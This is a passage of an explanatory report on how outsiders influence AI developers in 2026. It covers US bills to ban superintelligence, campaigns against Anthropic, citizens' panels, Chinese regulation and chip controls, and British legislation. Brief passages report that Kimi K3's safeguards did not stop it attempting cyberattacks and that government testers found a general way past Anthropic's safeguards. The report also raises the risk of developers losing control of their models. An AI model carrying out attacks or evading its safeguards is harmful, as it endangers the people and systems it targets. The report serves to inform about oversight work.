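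In March 2026 many organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the two conditions. It also demands an off-switch for powerful systems and criminal penalties for executives whose AI causes catastrophic harm, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. Unlike most individual signatories, unions can bargain with employers and mobilise members at elections.

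### The bills in Congress

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, introduced two bills, five and eleven months after the statement.

| | Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced in the Senate | March 25, 2026 | September 23, 2026 |
| House sponsor | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Greg Casar |
| What it would stop | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI development temporarily |
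| When the pause would end | When Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centres | When a new federal department is fully staffed and has set safety rules |
| What the sponsors cite | Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders", the 2023 pause letter, and AI executives | Recent AI incidents and the companies' own promises |

The statement's influence is clearest in the first bill. Sanders quoted almost all of it in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), crediting the scientists without naming FLI. He also quoted FLI's open letter of March 2023, which asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab did so, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same month.

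The moratorium bill covers any data centre used to develop or run AI at scale, as well as those above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI, so it targets AI more directly than the Ohio caps do. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The House version was introduced in June and went to committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

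The second bill has the same target as the statement, but Sanders and Casar credited no campaign when they announced it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the summer's hacking incidents and earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work that they could not make safe. Sanders still had contact with the campaigners through the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference that FLI lists among its projects, where he spoke on September 15. That week he also hosted a briefing on AI for other legislators. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

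The ban would be permanent, unlike the statement's prohibition, which could end. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is also the EU's upper threshold. Until the new department was ready, developers could not train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for some violations. If Congress passed the bill and developers obeyed it, this would be the fourth degree of influence.

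The definition of superintelligence would cause problems because a prosecutor could argue that it covers today's best models. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Crowell & Moring adds that one criterion is the ability to accelerate AI research, which OpenAI built its research intern to do.

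Opponents mainly object to what Americans would lose. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that a ban would delay medical and scientific advances and keep prices higher. Competition with China is the other common objection. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said some people in the tech industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such an agreement, but the American pause would not depend on reaching one. Staffing a new department and writing its rules could easily take more than a year, and the leading Chinese developers are probably less than a year behind their American rivals.

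Sanders replies that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to negotiate nuclear limits. But even some campaigners want less than a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

The bill has little chance while Trump is president. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly the day before the bill was introduced, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill has still influenced other proposals. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, built on it in a plan that would also ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill to prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

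### The call for red lines

A month before the superintelligence statement, a different coalition asked governments to agree on things AI must never do. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly on September 22, 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The first 200 signatories included ten Nobel laureates.

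The call includes examples of possible red lines, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to impersonate people, but leaves the choice to governments. This made the call easier to sign but harder to adopt, because a government that agrees with it has no text to put into law. The organisers wanted an international agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, no government is known to have adopted the call, and no such agreement exists.

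Some laws do contain red lines. The EU's AI Act has banned a few uses, such as social scoring, since February 2025, but legislators agreed on those bans long before the call. At the UN in September 2026, several leaders asked for slower and better coordinated AI development. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on FLI's behalf but said the situation required practical solutions.

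### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, chose a narrower target, Anthropic. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that people who want AI built as fast as possible also signed. The statement had at least 80 signatories on the first day and more than 1,000 within a week.

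The organisers accuse Anthropic of three things:

- *Racing.* Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet is trying to build it first. In its share prospectus the company told investors that each version of its Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reported.
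- *Weakening its promises.* In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate.
- *Lobbying.* CAIS alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

The documents support the first two charges, though people can disagree about whether those charges make Anthropic less safe than its rivals. Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. It asked for changes that weakened California's SB 1047 in 2024, but it supported SB 53 a year later and endorsed the compulsory audits in Illinois.

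Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions for The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and no direct public reply is known. A week later, in response to an Axios article about handing decisions to AI, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, but he did not say where those limits should be.

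After the share sale, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he also called for an industry slowdown and more regulation, but still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

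If the statement caused this delay, it reached the fourth degree of influence. The timing suggests that it may have contributed, but Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, and the hacking incidents had given every developer reason to be more careful. Without evidence from inside the company, the delay can't be credited to the campaign.

### How petitions might work

Petitions can make it safer for politicians to take up an unusual idea. A senator who proposes banning superintelligence may look eccentric, but less so if he can point to signatories such as Hinton and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Sanders used the statement this way in his moratorium bill. There is less evidence that the statement protected Republicans. Bannon signed it, but apart from Sanders, the sponsors named in reports on the two bills are Democrats. Republicans have been more willing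 to work with FLI on children's safety. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to cooperate with the institute on harm from AI companion apps.

A campaign can also damage a company's reputation, which matters most when the company needs investors, customers or recruits. The statement against Anthropic came when the company needed investors, but it had no visible effect on the share sale. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the largest amount in any initial public offering, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Investors may have disbelieved the criticism, or they may have bought shares because they believed Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI. Any damage to recruitment would take longer to appear.

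Employees are a third possible audience. Several current staff of AI companies endorsed the ban bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety group and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A ban therefore has some support inside the companies, but these employees see the technology at close range, so their endorsements don't show that a petition persuaded them. A few endorsements also fall far short of the near-unanimous staff revolt that brought back Sam Altman in 2023.

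Funding may make some groups less willing to criticise AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that safety groups avoid attacking Anthropic because its leaders fund so much of their field, and predicts that the share sale will increase that dependence. CAIS exaggerates in calling them roughly the field's "sole funder". FLI, for instance, has been funded mainly by a very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Still, the founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares could discourage criticism from groups that hope to receive some of the money.

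Some researchers worry that warnings about superintelligence help AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are. This objection was stronger in October 2025 than it is now, because the hacking incidents have since made the models look powerful and a petition adds little to that impression.

### How a citizens' panel works

Signatories choose themselves, and poll respondents usually answer without having studied the question. A citizens' panel, or citizens' assembly, is designed to avoid both problems. Organisers invite a large number of randomly chosen people, then select a group from those who accept so that it matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts who disagree with each other, discuss the evidence in small groups with a trained moderator, and vote on recommendations. The result estimates what the public would think if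 it had time to learn about the subject. A panel could therefore help show whether superintelligence had the public support that FLI's statement requires.

Belgium held a national panel on AI between February and April 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU governments. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends and gave the government their views on how the EU should handle AI. No developer is known to have changed anything as a result. The panel also came too late to influence the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which the European Parliament approved in March, before the panel had finished.

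Citizens' panels can influence national law when politicians commit to acting on their recommendations, as happened in Ireland. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the proposals, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. The assembly had no legal power, but it mattered because parliament had promised in advance to consider its report and voters had the final say.

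### Anthropic's experiment with public principles

A company can also ask the public directly what principles its AI should follow. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, then learns to prefer the answers that fit them better. Anthropic's staff wrote the original list. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested having members of the public write it instead.

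1. *Participants.* They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative in age, sex, income and region.
2. *Voting.* The participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. *Selection.* Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers kept statements that had broad support in both groups, merged duplicates and rewrote the rest as principles.
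4. *Training.* They trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, then compared the two.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what to avoid.

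The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. Their answers also reflected similar political opinions. The model that used the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age, race and disability. But both models were small by the standards of 2023, and nobody has published the same comparison for a current frontier model.

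Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products. In March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer document written by its own staff, with comments from outside experts. A principle that helps to train a model is part of what a developer builds, so even this small addition reaches the fourth degree of influence, because the scale measures the kind of change rather than its size. The participants had no leverage, because Anthropic had invited their advice and could ignore it.

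### Who chooses which advice to take

The main objection to panels run by companies is that the company picks the question, the participants and the recommendations it will follow, then gets credit for listening. When Anthropic ran one, its researchers decided which statements to remove and how to turn the others into principles. They asked participants how a chatbot should behave, but not whether Anthropic should build more capable models or how fast. All the participants were American, although people in many other countries use Claude.

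OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers and compared their views with its own written rules. It adopted some of the resulting changes and declined or postponed others.

Defenders of these exercises reply that advice can matter without being binding. Once a company publishes what people wanted, anyone can compare it with what the company did, which is how outsiders know that Anthropic used one of the public's principles in Claude 3. Elected governments are selective too. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–2020 climate convention "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them.

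But voters could remove Macron's government, whereas Anthropic's participants had no similar power. Publishing a panel's result helps only if someone can penalize the company for ignoring it. A developer could give a panel more weight by promising in advance to adopt any principle with a set level of support, such as 70%, or to explain each refusal in public. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have made such a promise. A parliament could avoid relying on company promises by convening the panel itself, letting the panel choose its own questions, and passing laws to enact the recommendations that parliament accepts.

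## Who can influence Chinese developers

Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek work under a government that voters cannot remove. Their staff cannot form an independent union, because the Communist Party controls the only legal union federation. Campaign groups survive only as long as officials tolerate them. Outsiders who want to change what these companies build must either persuade the Chinese government or control something the companies need.

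### What a chatbot needs before its release

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a government agency and a Communist Party office. Since August 2023, companies have had to register a chatbot or similar service with the CAC before offering it to the public in mainland China. A technical standard from 2024 sets out what this involves:

1. *Cleaning the data.* The company checks samples of its training data and drops any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
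2. *Testing the answers.* It draws questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 risks that range from subversion to discrimination. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
3. *Testing refusals.* The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.
4. *Official review.* The CAC's provincial office examines the results and can test the model itself. The national office makes the final decision.

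By March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services. The regulator has clearly reached the third degree of influence, and its data rules reach the fourth because they affect what companies build. Users see the result when DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. But the tests mostly concern political and social content, not biological weapons or loss of control, and companies don't have to register models they use only in-house.

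The state also has power over money, hardware and ownership. It set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. In September 2025 the CAC reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Beijing also forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

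On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive data if they have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or rank among the world's top ten. Companies must already register such exports in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports finding no precedent for this interim rule and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license.

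DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered within a week. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source projects. Online services such as chatbots are exempt. The rule isn't known to have stopped a release, but it gives the government advance notice when a company licenses a powerful model for use abroad.

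### Parliament and public opinion

The National People's Congress, China's parliament, has nearly 3,000 deputies who meet for about a week each year, and it has never rejected a government bill. Its Standing Committee passes most laws. In October 2025 the committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supports research and calls for better monitoring of risks, but gives developers no specific duties. The government included a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the ministries write the detailed rules.

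These bodies do respond to comments. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 required training data and AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of language models could guarantee. After companies, lawyers and academics objected, the CAC made changes that mainly helped the companies. The final version, published in July, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, exempted research, and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that had produced forbidden content. It took effect four months after the draft was published.

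Ordinary people have had some success by complaining publicly. In September 2020 a Chinese magazine described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to speed and run red lights, and the article caused an outcry. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect 18 months later require such platforms to protect workers' rights when they assign orders and set pay and hours. But officials decide which complaints may spread, and a campaign to stop Alibaba from building more capable models would need their permission.

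### American control of chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for selling the most advanced AI chips, and many of the machines that make them, to China, though it has changed the limits several times. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If all of these were H200s, their combined computing power would be roughly half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

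Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule in force since November 19 requires a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Congress wants to go further by attaching three bills to the annual defence bill.

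| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Tells the government to negotiate equipment controls with allies, then apply them to foreign companies |

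Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, agreed on December 3 to include them in the annual defence bill. Negotiators made one concession to equipment makers such as ASML, which will need American permission to service restricted machines already in China but won't be banned from doing so. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. Nvidia and the White House got a milder chip measure removed from the previous year's bill.

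### Do the controls change what Chinese companies build?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and Zhipu's reported delays this year are further evidence of a slowdown. But the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from catching up. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

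Evasion makes the effect of the controls hard to measure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1 that some of the company's chips had reached China illicitly. In July the US government accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model, a practice called distillation (OECD, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model*, 2026). If the accusation is true, K3 is poor evidence of what a Chinese company can do when it obeys the controls.

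There is less evidence that the controls change the kind of AI that Chinese companies build, though they do encourage efficiency. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to satisfy American rules, and its engineers wrote software to work around the limit. Moonshot's K3 achieved about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the company's previous model, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. But American developers want efficiency too, and Chinese companies are building the same kinds of coding agents and large language models as their American rivals. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which suggests it has not given up on scale.

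The main argument against the controls is that they give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its products. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest case supporters of tighter controls still have to answer. If the argument is right, the United States will gain a few years of delay and then lose its leverage.

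The controls also have no safety condition. Testing its models thoroughly would not get Moonshot any more chips, so the controls give it no reason to test them. The United States could in principle offer chips in return for tests or inspections, but none of the three bills is designed to do that.

### Foreign markets and open weights

Foreign regulators have some influence over Chinese apps. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, several countries moved to block it (Chu, 2025, *Tencent Cloud Becomes the Latest Chinese Tech Company to Incorporate DeepSeek*). South Korea got the clearest result, reaching the third degree of influence. Its data protection authority found that DeepSeek was sending users' prompts to a company in China, and new downloads stopped in February. DeepSeek ended those transfers and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned in late April, about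 ten weeks after downloads stopped.

This would not have worked against the model itself. Anyone in Seoul could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on a Korean server, without sending data to China or paying DeepSeek. A regulator can fine the Korean company that operates the server, but DeepSeek loses little. The regulator also cannot recall or fix copies that people have already downloaded.

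Foreign governments may gain some leverage as Chinese companies look for paying customers abroad. Zhipu, for example, now offers its models on Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon has to obey American and European law. The Chinese government has more leverage because it can intervene before a company publishes a model's weights.

### Why Moonshot removed hacking data

On October 23, 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Maier (2026) gives the most detailed account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting security flaws as training continued, and traced this to security content in its general data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

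The company then compared two versions on its own test, in which a model must turn known flaws in real software into working attacks. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released one solved 81%. The previous model, K3, solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore made the new model somewhat less dangerous, but it is still much better at hacking than K3.

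The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Because this standard is relative, Moonshot can allow its next model to hack better as soon as American companies release stronger ones.

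Several outside bodies could have influenced the decision:

- *The Chinese government.* Its draft of October 16 would ban exports of technology that lets AI generate malware. Moonshot can hardly have trained a new version in the week after that, but ministries had been consulting the industry since the first half of the year, so the company may have known what was coming.
- *Government testers abroad.* They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.
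- *The White House.* Its accusations in July gave Moonshot a reason to look responsible.

There is no public evidence that any of them asked for the cut, so for now the decision counts as Moonshot's own. If an outside body had caused it, it would be the fourth degree of influence, because the company changed what it built.

### China's proposals and its talks with Washington

China is more willing than the United States to support international bodies on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, and in February 2026 China voted for the UN's scientific panel. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that one of the panel's two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud. It also argues that companies' own safety assessments are "far from enough" and calls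 for independent tests and shared incident reporting. But China has not offered to open Alibaba or DeepSeek to foreign inspectors.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's commerce ministry gave the same concern as a reason for its export controls in October, but that doesn't show that the talks led to the controls.

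In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi said AI must remain "under human control", while Trump signalled that he did not want to slow it down, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. In November, in Shenzhen, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced the agreement afterwards, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked the other's systems. Neither agreement is known to require anything of Moonshot or OpenAI.

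### Would American rules hand China the lead?

Opponents of regulation in the United States often argue that it would let China win the race to build the most capable AI. This depends on three assumptions:

1. Rules would slow American companies by more than their present lead.
2. Chinese companies would not slow down as well.
3. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

American developers have a short lead over Chinese ones, of roughly three to six months. In July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described the lead as "shrinking by the month", but it grew on the Artificial Analysis index during the autumn.

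It also varies by task. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking, at least in the summer. It took full control in none of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's engine for running code, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average.

The best reply is that most proposed rules would shorten this lead only slightly. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident takes some staff time, and an audit can happen while the next model trains. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June, yet it still led the index in November. It has since chosen to delay training by at least six weeks, so it evidently thinks it has time to spare. Rules that make developers protect their models from theft could lengthen the lead.

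Chinese companies might slow down too. If they learn partly by distilling American models, as the US government alleges, slower American progress would give them less to copy. They already have to register their chatbots and pass official tests before release, which American companies do not have to do at home. Tighter chip controls would slow them further, and Congress could pass those together with safety rules.

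The argument is much stronger against a long pause that binds only American companies. The pause in the Sanders bill, for example, could easily outlast the American lead. Whether that would be worse than continuing depends on how likely developers are to lose control of their models, since a country gains nothing from being first to build an AI it cannot control. A pause in both countries would avoid the problem, but each government would need a way to check that the other's companies had stopped, and the talks have not produced one.

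## What countries without leading developers can do

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and their markets are too small to put much pressure on a foreign one. Britain is better placed than most. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is among the world's most respected testers of AI models. But Britain still has no law on frontier AI, more than two years after its government promised one.

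### Britain's promise of a law

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and its first King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" that July, as Jones (2026) reports in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The government then told a committee of MPs that it would soon consult the public on binding rules and give the institute a basis in law, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would deliver the law within a year.

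Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed in December 2025 that no bill was coming, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). By March 2026 there was still neither a bill nor a consultation, as the Computer Weekly opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* complained. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one.

The explanations for the delay have changed several times. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, suspected ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes media reports that linked the delay to hopes of avoiding American tariffs. In June 2025 Kyle said he wanted a broader bill, which would take longer but would also settle a dispute over copyright.

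In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in Andy Burnham's new government, argued at the Labour Party conference that Britain hardly needed an AI law. He said copyright already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country, and that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said Narayan was overstating the law (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer that copies books without permission risks a civil lawsuit, but it may train on anything it has licensed. Narayan's argument also applies only to training in Britain, and the models that most British people use come from California.

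Burnham gave the current reason on November 30, when he told senior MPs that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he has set no timetable for a bill. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" that November. He proposed four principles: people must stay in control of AI, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good. For now he has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

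The G20 works by consensus, so waiting for it gives the United States a veto. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Even if Trump changes his mind, the compact would come 40 months after the first King's Speech. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to act before the summit.

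### The campaign among MPs

Much of the pressure for a law comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that began contacting British legislators in December 2024. It asks them to sign a short statement saying that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and calling on the government to keep its promise of binding rules. By May 2026, 125 had signed, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. That is less than a tenth of the members of the two houses of Parliament, but the signatories include a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose.

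The Labour MP Alex Sobel has made two proposals based on the campaign. One was a "kill switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that it would let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down in an AI emergency. The government rejected the idea. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a switch needs international agreement to work. That is true of a model with copies in several countries, but a British switch could still stop an AI agent running only on British servers.

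Sobel's other proposal, which ControlAI drafted, is a bill that would make it a crime to develop or operate superintelligence in Britain and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It defines superintelligence by what a system could do, such as seriously damaging national security by making the authorities powerless. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, though it said it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

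If Narayan is right that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain, the ban would affect hardly anyone for now. Its value would be as an example to other countries. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel accepts that the ban may not produce an international agreement by itself, but he expects it to make the government confront the danger.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, has a plan that would affect today's models. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of compulsory incident reports and weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee wants a law in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and prevent a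 release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Parliament's human rights committee, which Sobel chairs, had asked in September for an AI law. The government's reply stressed the role of existing regulators.

Burnham's four principles resemble several of the business committee's recommendations, as its chair, Liam Byrne, told him. But Burnham gave other sources for his change of position, including a letter from the AI Security Institute and conversations with AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Some of the companies told him that they were worried about the pace and that governments should intervene. A recent cyberattack on the welfare ministry, in which he said the attackers had used AI, added to the urgency. The MPs have been heard, which is the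 first degree of influence, but the developers may have done more to persuade him.

### What voluntary testing gets, and what it cannot compel

The institute has done more than Parliament to change developers' behaviour. In November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed to let governments test their frontier models before release. The institute's researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to get round their safeguards, and tell the developers what they find.

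Developers have acted on some of these findings. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. The same month, Anthropic said it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way past them. Britain reached the third degree of influence without a law because it had skills that the companies found useful. Those skills are expensive, and the institute's annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart receives.

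Cooperation lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists three things that the voluntary arrangement cannot guarantee:

- access to a new model before its release
- disclosure of incidents
- action when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe

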